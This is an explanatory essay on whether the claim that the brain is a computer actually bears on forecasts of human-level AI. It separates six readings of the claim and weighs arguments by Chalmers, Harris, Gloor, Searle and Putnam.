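# Is "the brain is a computer" a substantive or a trivial premise in AI forecasting?

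## What does the dilemma say, and what can "the brain is a computer" mean?

The claim that the brain is a computer, or an information-processing system, is a premise in many arguments about the future of artificial intelligence (AI). The simplest is that brains produce human intelligence and brains are computers, so some computer can have human intelligence, and engineers who keep building better computers should eventually build one that does. Human-level AI is a machine that matches an average human across cognitive tasks. A timeline is a forecast of when such a machine will exist, usually given as probabilities spread over many years, with some probability that it never will.

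An AI timeline assigns probabilities to years, so a premise matters to it only if accepting the premise changes those probabilities. For example, in a survey that Müller and Bostrom published in 2016, the hundred most-cited AI researchers gave the years by which they thought human-level AI 10% and 50% likely, and the median answers were 2024 and 2050. The survey defined human-level AI as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Lukas Gloor cites these estimates, which are now too old to plan by, in an essay that Vinding (2018) answers paragraph by paragraph in *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*. Critics of the simple argument think that "the brain is a computer" has either too little evidence or too little content to change a timeline's probabilities.

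### Turing machines, automata and simulations

The strict meanings of "computer" mostly go back to the mathematician Alan Turing. A Turing machine is an abstract device with a tape of squares and a program. The philosopher John Searle, in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, lists its elementary operations: it can rewrite a 0 as a 1, rewrite a 1 as a 0, or shift the tape one square left or right. Each instruction in the program specifies an action and the condition for taking it. Turing proved that one such machine, the universal Turing machine, can imitate every other. According to the Church–Turing thesis, every algorithm, meaning a finite recipe that a person could follow mechanically, can be carried out by some Turing machine. A laptop is in effect a universal Turing machine with a limited tape.

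A finite-state automaton is simpler still. It has a fixed list of states, rules for which state follows which, and no tape. A subway turnstile is a physical example. A coin takes it from locked to unlocked, and a push locks it again.

A simulation is a computation whose states track those of another system closely enough for a given purpose. Searle's examples of simulated systems are weather systems, the New York stock market and airline flights over Latin America. Meteorologists simulate storms every day without concluding that storms are computers.

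### The argument

As an argument about dates, the dilemma has five steps:

1. Anyone who argues from "the brain is a computer" to a timeline uses the premise in some particular sense.
2. If the sense is strict, the premise is an empirical claim, and nobody has established it.
3. If the sense is loose, the premise is true, but it is true of almost everything, and a property that brains share with rocks tells a forecaster nothing about when human-level AI will arrive.
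4. Every sense is either strict or loose.
5. So in every sense the premise either lacks support or has no bearing on the timeline.

This numbered version of the dilemma is a reconstruction. The closest earlier versions are about the mind and do not mention dates. A contributor to The New York Review of Books, discussing remarks by Maynard Smith, observed that if match sticks and string count as analog computers, almost everything does, and that the same is true of digital computers. The contributor called the result a dilemma. Brains can trivially be described in computational terms, but people who ask whether the brain is a computer want to know whether it is one intrinsically. Searle raised the same worry in an address to the American Philosophical Association in Los Angeles on March 30, 1990. He wanted to know how the brain produces mental phenomena, and he thought that calling it a digital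 computer in the sense that the stomach, the solar system and the state of Kansas are digital computers did not answer that question.

An exchange between Gloor and Vinding illustrates the strict horn in AI forecasting. Gloor argues that if AI research stalls, researchers could fall back on whole brain emulation (a simulation of a particular brain's internal processes, detailed enough to reproduce its behaviour). He describes this as an exact copy of the brain's pattern of computation and calls it the "foolproof" route. Vinding answers that many people doubt emulation is possible. Some think that one high-resolution scan would miss the brain's dynamic workings. Others think that a digital computer cannot adequately simulate the brain's physical complexity, or cannot solve the binding problem (how the brain joins separate features into a single experience). Vinding lists these doubts without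 arguing for them, so they show that the premise is contested, which is all step 2 needs, but not that it is false.

To refute the dilemma, a defender has to produce one reading that is both well supported and informative about dates. A reading is informative if a forecaster who learned it was true would give different odds to at least some years than one who learned it was false. Shifting probability away from "never" would count, even if the reading did not favour any particular decade.

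Step 3 looks like the weak point, because it assumes that a claim true of almost everything is uninformative, and such a claim can still be informative. Searle thinks it obvious that a digital computer can simulate the operations of the brain, and he sets the matter aside as trivial because it would not explain how brains work. But it matters to someone estimating whether machines will ever match people, and it would matter no less if computers could simulate stomachs too. The computer scientist Gordana Dodig-Crnkovic makes the point more generally in *A Dialogue Concerning Two World Systems* (Dodig-Crnkovic and Müller, 2009), where she remarks that science prizes universal laws above all others.

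### When everything is a computer

Still, the loose horn has force against some claims, most clearly in the debate over pancomputationalism, the view that everything computes. In the limited form of this view, every physical system carries out at least one computation; in the unlimited form, every system carries out every computation. Müller (2014), in *Pancomputationalism*, starts from a difficulty for any theory of the form "everything is X". A defender of such a theory cannot point to some things that are X and others that are not, and so has to explain what would not have been X if the world had been different. Without that explanation, the theory risks having no content.

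Müller considers what someone might mean by calling a ball's bouncing and coming to rest computation. One possibility is that the bouncing is nothing but computing, so that the world is a computer. He thinks this leads to absurdity. If computation fixed the physical facts, then two processes that performed the same computation would be the same physical process, and a computer model of a hurricane would produce a hurricane. This view also reverses the dependence of computation on physics, since very different hardware can run the same program.

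A second possibility is that a computational description explains the ball's behaviour completely. Müller objects that a physical process does not settle which description is the right one. His example is the string 000110111001. If the first eight digits are four pairs of inputs and the last four are the outputs, he writes, one might surmise that the process is addition. As the string stands, however, the output is 1 exactly when the two inputs match, which is not addition. If the names 0 and 1 are swapped throughout, it becomes addition without carrying. This supports Müller's objection, because the physics of a device does not determine which labelling to use.

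Müller thinks the claim survives only as a metaphor, in the sense that people can often usefully describe a process as computational. He considers the metaphor insightful as long as nobody treats it as a theory. A forecaster needs more than the metaphor, because the usefulness of a description to scientists does not settle what any machine could be made to do.

Some computational claims about the brain can still be substantive. Miłkowski argues in *Objections to Computationalism* that only the unlimited view is catastrophic. If everything computes something, but different things compute differently, there is still a fact to discover about what kind of computation is special to brains.

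### Six readings

"Strict" and "loose" are too coarse for the rest of the analysis, because "the brain is a computer" can mean at least six things. Müller asks what would count against a claim, which is a good question to ask about each of them.

The mapping reading is the least demanding, since it requires only that someone could pair states of the brain with states of some abstract computation so that the physical sequence matches the computational one. Philosophers say that a physical system implements a computation when it carries that computation out, and on this reading such a pairing is enough for implementation. Hilary Putnam and Searle used such pairings in triviality arguments, which conclude that on a loose account of implementation every physical object carries out every computation. Searle's example was a wall that runs the WordStar word processor. It is hard to think of anything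 that would make the mapping reading false.

On the information reading, "the brain is a computer" means that states of the brain are statistically related to other things and affect one another. For example, activity in the visual system varies with the light that reaches the eye, and it alters what the brain does next. On Miłkowski's minimal definition, a thing carries structural information if its state can vary at all, and information processing happens wherever such things cause changes in one another. He grants that all physical causation then counts as information processing. A brain would fail to meet this definition only if it never changed or its changes had no effects.

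The machine reading holds that the brain consists of law-governed parts that interact in law-governed ways. An immaterial soul that moved neurons would refute it, but few scientists expect to find one. Searle complains that writers on the subject often treat "is the brain a physical mechanism?" and "is the brain a digital computer?" as one question, so that anyone who answers no to the second seems to believe in souls. Treating them as one question also makes the good evidence for the machine reading seem to support the much stronger claim that the brain is a digital computer.

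That stronger claim, the computing reading, is that the brain works by computing, in a restricted sense that excludes rocks and stomachs. Its defenders must explain the restriction, and they disagree about it. Searle mentions proposals that require causal relations among program states, or a mechanism that people can program and control. He doubts that any of them addresses what he considers the real problem, that computation always depends on an observer's interpretation. Miłkowski takes the claim literally and thinks it is probably true. It would be false if a full explanation of thought turned out to be like that of digestion, involving a lot of chemistry but not needing the notion of computation.

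The simulation reading is a claim more about digital computers than about brains. It holds that a digital computer with enough memory and time could in principle reproduce the brain's intelligent behaviour. This would be false if intelligence depended on a brain process that no digital computer could approximate well enough. The reading does not require anyone to understand the mind first. A writer in The New Atlantis points out that people could build a completely accurate model of the brain and still not understand the mind.

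Only the cost reading includes a date. It is the claim that this reproduction will be affordable on hardware available by a stated year. This could be false even if the simulation reading is true, because the brain might need to be copied in so much detail that running the copy would be unaffordable, or because hardware might stop improving.

The table applies the readings to four objects. For objects without intelligence, the last two rows are about whatever behaviour an engineer might want to reproduce.

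| Reading | Rock | Stomach | Pocket calculator | Brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mapping | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Information | Yes, minimally | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Machine | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, barring souls |
| Computing | No | No | Yes | Open question |
| Simulation | Yes, to a good approximation | Yes, to a good approximation | Yes | Open question; Searle says yes |
| Cost | Yes for its rolling, no for every atom | Yes for a coarse model, no for every molecule | Yes, on any phone | Depends on the detail and the year |

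The mapping, information and machine rows hardly vary between objects, and the loose horn of the dilemma applies to those readings. The computing row does distinguish between the objects, but this alone does not make it informative about dates, since the calculator passes and nobody has based a forecast on that. The cost row depends on how much detail the job requires, for both a rock and a brain.

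### Why the readings do not form a ladder

If the readings ran from weak to strong, evidence for a strong one would support all the weaker ones. In his dialogue with Dodig-Crnkovic, Müller lists seven theses that are meant to be ordered this way, from "The universe is a computer" down to the claim that people can describe all processes as if they were computational. He expects that anyone who accepts one thesis will probably accept those below it. He thinks the last thesis is probably true but has no content about the world. Dodig-Crnkovic accepts the first six, and would accept the seventh if it were worded in terms of models rather than metaphor.

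The six readings of "the brain is a computer" have no such order. Planets are the standard example of something that can be simulated but does not compute. Astronomers calculate orbits very accurately on digital machines. Yet Built In's *Is the Human Brain a Computer?* reproduces a passage in which a critic of computational accounts of the mind calls it absurd to say that planets solve differential equations to stay in orbit. If brains were like planets in this respect, the computing reading would be false and the simulation reading true, so a forecaster could drop the claim that the brain is a computer and still keep the forecast.

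Conversely, the brain could be a computer that no digital computer can reproduce exactly. An analog computer works with continuously varying quantities, such as voltages, instead of separate digits. Miłkowski notes that some theorists think the brain is an analog computer and can therefore compute functions that no Turing machine, and so no digital computer, can. It is unclear how much this would matter, since a machine could do everything a person does at work without copying the brain exactly.

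The machine reading also doesn't entail the simulation reading on its own. Searle thinks the step is easy because, by the Church–Turing thesis, a digital computer can simulate anything that someone can characterise precisely enough as a set of steps. Pigliucci (2013) quotes with approval a passage that denies this entailment, even for a brain that is "rule-governed", and asks people to stop treating the thesis as decisive. Pigliucci has the stronger argument, because the thesis concerns step-by-step procedures that a person could follow. Whether such a procedure can capture what a brain does is a question about physics and biology, and Searle assumes that it can when he says "precisely enough".

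Some of the readings entail others. The cost reading entails the simulation reading, because a simulation can be affordable only if it is possible. The computing reading entails the mapping reading on any account of computation that requires a pairing of states plus something more. The computing reading also entails the simulation reading if we add the premises that a Turing machine can perform the kind of computations the brain performs and that those computations account for intelligent behaviour. Arguments that go straight from "the brain computes" to "a computer could do it" usually leave both premises unstated.

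### Consciousness

Whether a human-level machine would be conscious is a separate question from all six. Timelines concern what systems can do, and Gloor's definitions of advanced AI leave consciousness open, as most forecasters' definitions can. Searle, for example, denies that running a program is enough for having a mind, but says in the same address that a digital computer can simulate the operations of the brain. A reader could accept both claims and expect machines that prove theorems and run companies without being conscious.

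For forecasting purposes, a simulated brain is better compared to a simulated calculator than to a simulated stomach. One could object that a simulated stomach digests nothing, so a simulated brain should not be expected to think. But a simulated calculator gives correct sums, because its product is an answer, which is equally good whichever machine produces it. Much of what people do for a living is of this kind. Consciousness would matter to a timeline only if some human ability depended on it. For example, if a machine that could not solve the binding problem, which is on Vinding's list, also failed at tasks that people manage, human-level AI would be harder to reach. Otherwise, the timeline would not change.

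## Which forecasting arguments use the claim, and in which sense?

Forecasters rarely use the exact words "the brain is a computer". Sam Harris's TED talk *Can we build AI without losing control over it?* (2016) starts from the claim that intelligence is information processing. *The Singularity* (2010), by the philosopher David Chalmers, starts from the claim that the brain is a machine. Lukas Gloor's *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the Center on Long-Term Risk essay that Vinding criticises, refers to copying the brain's "pattern of computation".

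The table splits the three arguments into premises. The middle column gives the reading the wording suggests, and the last column gives the reading the conclusion depends on.

| Premise | Reading suggested | Reading needed |
|---|---|---|
| Harris 1: intelligence is information processing in physical systems | Information | Simulation |
| Harris 2: people will keep improving their intelligent machines | None | None |
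| Harris 3: humans are not at or near the peak of intelligence | None | None |
| Chalmers 1: the human brain is a machine | Machine | Machine |
| Chalmers 2: people will be able to emulate this machine before long | Simulation and cost | Simulation and cost |
| Chalmers 3: if people emulate it, there will be AI | None | None |
| Gloor 1: a computer could run a copy of the brain's pattern of computation | Computing and simulation | Simulation |
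| Gloor 2: hardware, scanning and neuroscience may be good enough this century | Cost | Cost |
| Gloor 3: nobody can be very confident that both copying and ordinary AI research will fail | None | None |

### Harris on information processing

Harris challenges anyone who doubts that superintelligent AI is possible to find a mistake in his three assumptions. He calls the first "a little bit more than an assumption" and gives two reasons for it. People have already built machines with superhuman ability in narrow domains, and mere matter can produce general intelligence, the ability to think flexibly across many domains, because the atoms in human heads do it.

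The point about atoms supports the machine reading. It rules out souls but leaves open whether digital computers, the machines engineers are now improving, can do what those atoms do. *Sam Harris TED Talk* (Davey, 2016), a summary of the talk for the Future of Life Institute, has the same gap. It concludes that nothing in principle prevents general intelligence in machines, since they too are made of matter. Kettles are also made of matter, so this doesn't show that digital computers can have general intelligence.

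Harris needs the simulation reading to close the gap. He had asserted it a year before the talk in *Can We Avoid a Digital Apocalypse?* (Harris 2015), where he writes that there is no reason to think a sufficiently advanced digital computer could not match the brain's general intelligence. He never states this as a separate assumption in the talk. Near the end, he moves from "information processing" to "some appropriate computational system" within one sentence, as if they were the same thing. They are very different on the minimal definition of information processing, because a stomach processes information in that sense.

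The psychologist Steven Pinker has a more specific version of Harris's first assumption. He explains knowledge as patterns in matter or energy that are systematically related to states of the world, and reasoning as physical operations that transform these patterns and are designed to preserve the relations. He explains purpose as the control of operations by the difference between a current state and a goal state. A rock does not process information in this sense. Pinker adds that artificial systems that achieve intelligence vindicate the idea that information processing is enough for it. If he is right, the best evidence for the first assumption comes from the machines people have built, and a forecaster could cite them without taking a view about brains.

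Harris also says that the rate of progress doesn't matter, because any progress is enough. As stated, this is false, because progress can continue forever without reaching the human level. If engineers closed half of the remaining distance to 80% of human ability every year, machines would keep improving but never pass 80%. When Chalmers argues that human-level AI would lead to superintelligence, he avoids this problem by stipulating that each generation of machines exceeds the last by at least a fixed amount. Harris makes no such stipulation, so his second assumption has to include the claim that progress won't level off below the human level. The simulation reading would rule out one reason for levelling off, a limit on what digital computers can do at all, but not others, such as a shortage of money or ideas.

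Harris gives no date for human-level AI in the talk and does not think he needs one. Some researchers offer reassurance by saying that superintelligence is 50 or 100 years away. He calls this "a total non sequitur", since nobody knows how long it will take to create the conditions for building it safely. His argument therefore bears on the probability that human-level AI never arrives. A forecaster who accepted all three assumptions should lower that probability, perhaps by a lot, but would have no reason to prefer 2040 to 2140 as the arrival date. The third assumption does not affect the probability, because it concerns machines that exceed human ability.

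### Landgrebe and Smith's reply to Harris

Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI software company, and the philosopher Barry Smith think no amount of progress will be enough. In *Sam Harris and the Myth of Machine Intelligence*, they complain that Harris never asks what intelligence is. They follow the philosopher Max Scheler in defining it as the capability to adapt suddenly to new situations, through actions that serve the organism's goals and that it has not practised or tried before.

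Their main argument is mathematical, and Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, defend it at book length. Every AI system is an algorithm, and so a piece of mathematics. The brain is a complex system, by which they mean one with seven properties:

- New kinds of parts and new patterns of interaction keep appearing in it.
- Its parts interact in irregular ways that no experiment can repeat exactly.
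- Several forces act on it at once.
- Its long-run behaviour does not average out, as the behaviour of a gas in a sealed container does.
- It runs on a supply of energy and never settles into equilibrium.
- Its behaviour depends on surroundings that have no fixed boundary.
- It is chaotic, so differences in its starting state that are too small to measure lead to different outcomes.

Landgrebe and Smith claim that mathematical models of such a system can capture only its regularly repeating patterns, such as the cycle of sleep and waking. They conclude that no computer will ever emulate the intelligence of a crow or a rabbit, let alone a person. Their argument directly challenges the simulation reading without assuming that souls exist.

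Jonathan Simon's 2023 *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)* gives the best answer by distinguishing between copying a particular system and making another system of the same type. Meteorologists may never predict to the minute when a particular hurricane will reach land, but they can build models that behave as hurricanes generally do. Surviving death as a computer program may require an exact copy of a particular brain, but human-level AI requires only a system with human-level intelligence, which Simon points out is different from being as complex as a human.

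Simon also doubts that people deal with complex surroundings as well as Landgrebe and Smith's argument requires. People cope with hurricanes using rough approximations, and computer models are among the best of these. If rough approximations are good enough for people, an AI system can use them too. If complexity did matter, he thinks digital systems could have it. Deep learning systems, for example, keep changing as they train, and their training can be close to chaotic.

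In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, William Rapaport (2024) objects to the word "impossible", arguing that Landgrebe and Smith show at most that nobody can model the brain perfectly with the mathematics now available. They repeatedly refer to "existing" or "known" types of model, which does not rule out future types. He also notes that the specialists they cite on complex systems describe such systems as algorithmic. Human-level AI also does not require a perfect model, because people differ in intelligence and a machine would only have to fall somewhere in the human range. Landgrebe and Smith concede part of this, since they accept that machine translation works by approximating a subset of what the human language system produces. How large such a subset can become is an empirical question that their seven properties do not settle.

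These replies refute the claim of impossibility, but they don't establish the simulation reading. Simon says that someone still has to show that a type-level emulation of human intelligence is possible. The complaint about definitions is also partly fair. For a timeline, Harris can define intelligence by what a system can do, and his phrase about flexible thinking across domains is a start. But he presents his first assumption as a claim about what intelligence consists of, and he says too little about what that is to show that digital computers can have intelligence.

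### Chalmers on the brain as a machine

Chalmers's emulation argument is more careful. By "AI" he means human-level AI or better, and he stipulates that behaviour alone measures intelligence. He requires an emulation to replicate only "approximate patterns of behavior", which is less than the perfect model that Landgrebe and Smith consider impossible. He concludes that there will be AI before long unless something such as a disaster, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban prevents people from using their ability to build it.

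Chalmers's first premise is the machine reading of the claim, since he defines "machine" in the same terms. He supports it by observing that every organ of the body, including the brain, appears to be a machine, so he relies on a property that the brain shares with other organs. The argument needs this premise to bring the brain under a general claim about machines, but the premise is nearly uncontroversial, so few forecasters would learn anything from it.

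The argument depends mostly on its second premise. Chalmers derives this premise from the claims that microphysical processes can be simulated arbitrarily closely and that we can emulate a machine by simulating its microphysics closely enough. The first claim is close to the physical Church–Turing thesis, which says that a Turing machine can compute whatever a physical system does. Chalmers therefore avoids Searle's mistake of relying on the mathematical Church–Turing thesis, but he needs evidence about physics.

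Neither of Chalmers's two claims includes a timeline. A computer might be able in principle to simulate every particle in a brain even if running the simulation never became practical. To support "before long", he relies on the observation that scientists keep getting better at understanding and simulating biological machines, with no limit in sight. He also sets a generous deadline by defining "before long" as within centuries.

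In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers answered 26 commentaries on the article. One commentator, Arkady Plotnitsky, had suggested that the brain might be too complex to emulate in time. Chalmers replied with what he called "seat-of-the-pants estimates". He thought it more than likely that by 2100 people would be able to simulate individual cells, their connections and their plasticity very well. He allowed another century for any other important structure inside neurons and in the brain as a whole, and another after that for the body and its environment.

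Chalmers's schedule is about cells, but his argument that emulation is possible is about microphysics. If simulating cells and their connections is enough to reproduce intelligent behaviour, three centuries looks conservative. If only a particle-by-particle simulation is enough, he has shown at most that emulation is possible in principle, and his schedule doesn't apply. So his second premise depends on how much detail the brain's intelligence requires, and that does not follow from either the machine reading or his claim about microphysics.

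Chalmers does not base his forecasts for nearer dates on the emulation argument. In 2010 he wrote that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, and he gave it a probability somewhat over one-half by 2100. He also rejected extrapolating from hardware trends. He thought the main obstacle was software, because researchers had not come close to finding the right algorithms.

Chalmers agreed on that point with one of his critics. A 2009 post on the blog Rationally Speaking attacked a talk he gave but granted that intelligence comes from the activity of a physical brain. The writer thought that computing power could not be the problem, because existing machines already far exceeded the human mind in power and speed but were nowhere near intelligent. This argument assumes an estimate of the brain's computing power. Even if the estimate is right, the objection counts against forecasts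 that depend only on faster hardware, and Chalmers's forecast does not.

### What if AI need not compute?

Several critics accept that the brain is physical but deny that a computer could match it. Chalmers names J. R. Lucas, Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose, though he notes that Lucas argues that people are more than any machine. Chalmers replies in the 2010 article that nothing in his argument requires an AI to be "a computational system at all". If the brain relies on non-algorithmic quantum processes, as Penrose thinks, engineers could build artificial systems that use the same processes.

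In 2012 Chalmers made a similar reply to Susan Greenfield, Francis Heylighen and Chris Nunn, who suggested that intelligence is more than information processing and worried that AI would leave out understanding, embodiment and culture. He answered that his argument does not depend on equating intelligence with information processing. If we equate it with understanding instead, the argument still gives reason to expect machines with human-level understanding. To include embodiment and culture, he said, engineers could put an AI in a robot among other intelligent systems, or simulate a brain together with its surroundings, which would take more resources. Selmer Bringsjord had argued that people exceed what Turing machines can do and that AI cannot. Chalmers saw little reason to believe either claim, and added that if people do exceed Turing machines, natural processes must make this possible,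 and an artificial system could use those processes too.

This is a good reply if the question is whether human-level AI will ever exist, but it makes the date harder to forecast. If the brain depends on a process that no digital computer can reproduce, then computers cannot simulate all microphysical processes arbitrarily closely, and Chalmers loses one of the two claims that supported his second premise. He can still expect engineers to eventually learn to build with whatever physics the brain uses. But forecasters could not use the price of digital computing, progress in simulating cells on digital computers, or forecasts based on biological anchors (quantities such as the brain's estimated computing power) to estimate how close the engineers were.

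How much the reply weakens forecasts based on computing trends depends on which processes the brain needs. Dreyfus denied that the brain follows symbolic rules, and Chalmers suggests that it may rely instead on connectionist processes, meaning networks of simple units joined by adjustable connections. Ordinary computers can run such networks, so if that is all the brain needs, trends in computing remain relevant. Penrose's quantum processes would require a kind of device that nobody has built, so there is no trend to extrapolate. Simon mentions an intermediate case, neural organoids, which are programmable assemblies of living nerve cells. They already exist, but a forecaster would have to follow progress in growing tissue, which may not keep pace with progress in making chips.

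Chalmers loses little by this answer, because he had already rejected hardware trends and allowed for centuries. But someone who dates human-level AI from the falling cost of computation cannot answer Penrose in the same way and keep the date. Suppose this forecaster sees a 10% chance that human-level AI needs non-computational hardware. They can then use the computing trend to date only the other 90% of the forecast. They have to spread the remaining 10% thinly over a long period and leave a good part of it on "never".

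### Gloor on copying the brain as a fallback

Gloor argues that even if ordinary AI research stalled, researchers could eventually emulate the brain, as long as hardware progress did not stop completely. He defines an emulation as a copy that matches the brain's inputs and outputs, and also its internal states at every point in the computation. Making one would require powerful hardware, scanners that capture every detail relevant to cognition, and enough neuroscience "to correctly draw the right abstractions". He calls the available estimates crude and thinks people may meet all three requirements well before 2100.

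The phrase "pattern of computation" suggests the computing reading, but Gloor could replace it with "the processes that produce intelligent behaviour", as Chalmers in effect does. The fallback would still work if a digital computer could reproduce those processes. The computing reading could, however, reduce the amount of detail the fallback has to copy. An engineer who copies a pocket calculator can copy its logic and ignore its individual electrons, because the sums do not depend on them. If the brain computes in a similar way, there should be a level of description below which the details do not matter, and finding that level is what Gloor means by drawing the right abstractions. If the brain doesn't compute, such a level might still exist, but this argument would give no reason to expect it.

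Vinding replies that whether emulation is possible, let alone feasible, is an open question. He has doubts about scanning, physical complexity and binding, and he also suspects that the people who write most about emulation are biased. They are often transhumanists, who favour using technology to overcome human biological limits, and many of them hope emulation will save them from death. This is a reason to be wary of their estimates, but it isn't evidence that emulation would fail.

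Gloor's best answer, in the same part of his essay, is that anyone who thinks superintelligence is highly unlikely ever to arrive must be confident that improvements in AI software will never bridge the gap to the human level, and that emulation will not work either, even though hardware keeps improving. He sees no good reason for great confidence in either claim, "let alone both". His argument works even if it is an open question whether emulation would work. Vinding's doubts show that Gloor should not have called emulation "foolproof", but they would have to be much stronger to justify a probability near zero. Vinding responds to this argument mainly by asking what "superintelligence" means, which is reasonable but doesn't make either claim more certain.

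Brain emulation is still a weaker fallback than it appears, because it could fail for the same reason as ordinary AI research. Suppose a forecaster gives ordinary research a 30% chance of never reaching the human level, and emulation a 40% chance of failing whatever happens to ordinary research. The chance that both fail is then 0.3 × 0.4, or 12%. But ordinary research might fail because human intelligence depends on something no digital computer can do, in which case emulation on one would fail too. If the failure of ordinary research raises emulation's chance of failing to 80%, the chance that both fail is 24%. The simulation reading matters a great deal here, because a forecaster who is confident in it can discount the most obvious cause of a double failure.

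The doubt about scanning is a weaker objection to human-level AI than to survival by uploading. A copy meant to continue a particular person's life might need details that a single scan missed. For AI, Simon's distinction applies, so the copy can differ from the original as long as it thinks roughly as well. Researchers would still need to know how connections between neurons change as a brain learns, but they could study that in many brains over many years.

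Vinding's remarks about hardware also affect the date. He writes that Moore's law (roughly, that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years) must end within a decade in its original form for silicon, and that other measures of hardware progress show signs of slowing. Gloor's condition, that progress not stop completely, is too weak for the same reason as Harris's "any progress". Hardware could improve forever and still level off below what an emulation needs. If hardware growth slows but doesn't level off, the fallback still works but arrives later.

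### An argument from evolution

Chalmers's second argument for human-level AI makes no claim about what kind of thing the brain is. Its premises are that evolution produced human-level intelligence and that, if evolution could do so, people can produce AI before long. Engineers have foresight, which evolution lacked, so they should be able to produce human-level intelligence much faster. To exclude miracles, Chalmers suggests adding that evolution worked "mechanically and nonmiraculously", which amounts to applying the machine reading to the history of life.

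Landgrebe and Smith reject this route too. They say that nobody can create an environment that mimics biological evolution, or emulate the early humans from whom our intelligence evolved. Chalmers answers that engineers need only a process similar enough to produce an intelligent system, and that it could take a very different path. The forecast date depends heavily on how much of evolutionary history they can skip. According to the Alignment Forum's *Evolutionary argument for human-level AI*, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimate that matching the computing power of the whole evolution of intelligence would take more than a century of progress at the pace of Moore's law.

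Shulman and Bostrom also point out that intelligence might evolve on only a tiny fraction of planets, but anyone who asks how it evolved must be on one of them. Our existence is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that intelligence is easy to produce. Chalmers agrees with them that some evidence avoids this problem, such as the separate evolution of intelligence in octopuses. He still concluded in 2012 that emulation should have the primary role and the evolutionary argument a secondary one.

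The argument from evolution also needs a premise about digital computers. Evolution worked with living tissue, but artificial evolution on a computer would produce programs, so it can reach the human level only if some program can. Neither the history of life nor the existence of brains shows that one can.

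## Does every physical object implement every computation?

How substantive the mapping reading is depends on what a physical system has to do to implement a computation. If it is enough to pair the system's physical states with the computation's states, and someone can find such a pairing for any object, then a rock is a computer in the same sense as a brain, and may even run the same programs.

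### The simple mapping account

Schweizer (2019), in *Computation in Physical Systems*, defends the most permissive answer, which philosophers call the simple mapping account. On this account, a system performs a computation if its physical states can be paired with the computation's abstract states so that the physical states follow one another in the order the computation's rules require. A turnstile easily meets this condition because we can pair "arm blocked" with the locked state and "arm free" with the unlocked state, and the arm then changes as the automaton's rules require.

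The account is attractive because it adds nothing to the mathematics of computation and explains how machines made of cogs, water pipes or transistors can all do the same sum. Schweizer points out that computer scientists already work this way, describing parking ticket dispensers and traffic light controllers as finite-state automata without asking what the designers intended or how the insides work. But the account puts no limit on which physical states people may group together before pairing them with computational states, and the triviality arguments rely on this freedom.

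### Putnam's rock

Hilary Putnam claimed to prove, in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), that every ordinary open system implements every finite-state automaton. An open system is one that its surroundings can affect, so rocks, walls and brains all count.

The proof starts with automata that take no input. Once such an automaton has started, its rules fix everything it will do. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) quotes and reconstructs Putnam's example, an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B. Over seven steps it goes A, B, A, B, A, B, A. The physical system can be anything, such as a rock lying in a garden from 12:00 to 12:07.

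Putnam makes two assumptions about physics. One is a principle of physical continuity, which he uses only at the end of the proof. The more important one is that the rock is never in the same complete physical state twice, where a complete state includes every detail of the rock. His reason is that light and gravity carry signals from natural clocks to every ordinary object, and these signals leave it slightly different from moment to moment. *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning wont fix it* (Bishop 2020) quotes a passage in which Putnam adds that this assumption need not be a law of physics, as long as it is true of ordinary large objects. Chalmers is willing to grant it. Signals from several sources might occasionally cancel out and let an object repeat a state, but Putnam's conclusion would be startling even if it held only for objects that never do.

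The argument then takes four steps:

1. Divide the seven minutes into seven intervals of one minute.
2. Collect all the complete states that the rock passes through in each interval, and call the collections s1 to s7. Since the rock never repeats a state, no state belongs to two collections.
3. Define a larger physical state, a, that the rock is in whenever its complete state belongs to s1, s3, s5 or s7. Define b in the same way from s2, s4 and s6.
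4. Pair a with A, and b with B.

The rock now goes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a, as the automaton requires. Grouping the same seven collections differently gives a different automaton. The last column of the table shows an automaton that cycles through three states, C, D and E.

| Interval | Rock's states | Two-state automaton | Three-state automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00–12:01 | s1 | A | C |
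| 12:01–12:02 | s2 | B | D |
| 12:02–12:03 | s3 | A | E |
| 12:03–12:04 | s4 | B | C |
| 12:04–12:05 | s5 | A | D |
| 12:05–12:06 | s6 | B | E |
| 12:06–12:07 | s7 | A | C |

Putnam uses the clock only to pick out the collections a and b. Once he has picked them out, each is a fixed range of physical conditions, and the rock is either in that range or not. Chalmers therefore thinks people misread the argument if they object that a and b are not real states because their meaning changes with the time.

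Putnam also wants the rock's being in a to cause it to be in b, and he uses continuity to argue that it does. He imagines a mathematically omniscient being who knows that the rock is in a at some moment and what the surroundings are doing to it then. The being can work out the rock's complete state from this. If the being also knows what the surroundings will do later, it can work out how the rock will change, and therefore that the rock will be in b during the next minute.

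Since we can divide time into as many intervals as we like, the argument covers automata of any size. If an automaton without input described everything a brain does in an afternoon, the rock would implement it too. Putnam was arguing against computational functionalism, the view that to have a mind is to implement the right automaton. If he is right, anyone who holds this view must accept that rocks have minds.

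### Searle's wall

Searle reached a similar conclusion by considering what computers can be made of. Philosophers who favour computational theories often point out that the material doesn't matter. One of them, Ned Block, described logic gates worked by cats, mice and cheese, and another, Zenon Pylyshyn, imagined pigeons trained to peck as a Turing machine. Searle thinks this should worry them. He argues that a carburettor can be made of brass or steel but not of pigeons, because it has to produce a particular physical effect, whereas a computer only needs states that we can treat as 0s and 1s, and we can treat the states of anything that way.

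Searle therefore claims that somewhere in the wall behind him there is a pattern of molecule movements with the same structure as WordStar, and that a big enough wall would be running every program, including any that the brain runs. He did not try to prove this. Schweizer reports that Jack Copeland later supplied a proof, although Copeland himself went on to reject the simple mapping account.

Searle accepts that a tighter definition of computation could probably exclude walls. His main point is that being a 0 or a 1 is not a physical property like mass, from which he concludes that nothing computes except relative to an observer who interprets it. He compares computers to chairs. We might find objects in nature with the shape of a chair, but they would function as chairs only for people who used them that way. Similarly, he allows that we might find events in his brain that match the structure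 of vi, a text editor, but they would be a computation only if somebody interpreted them as one.

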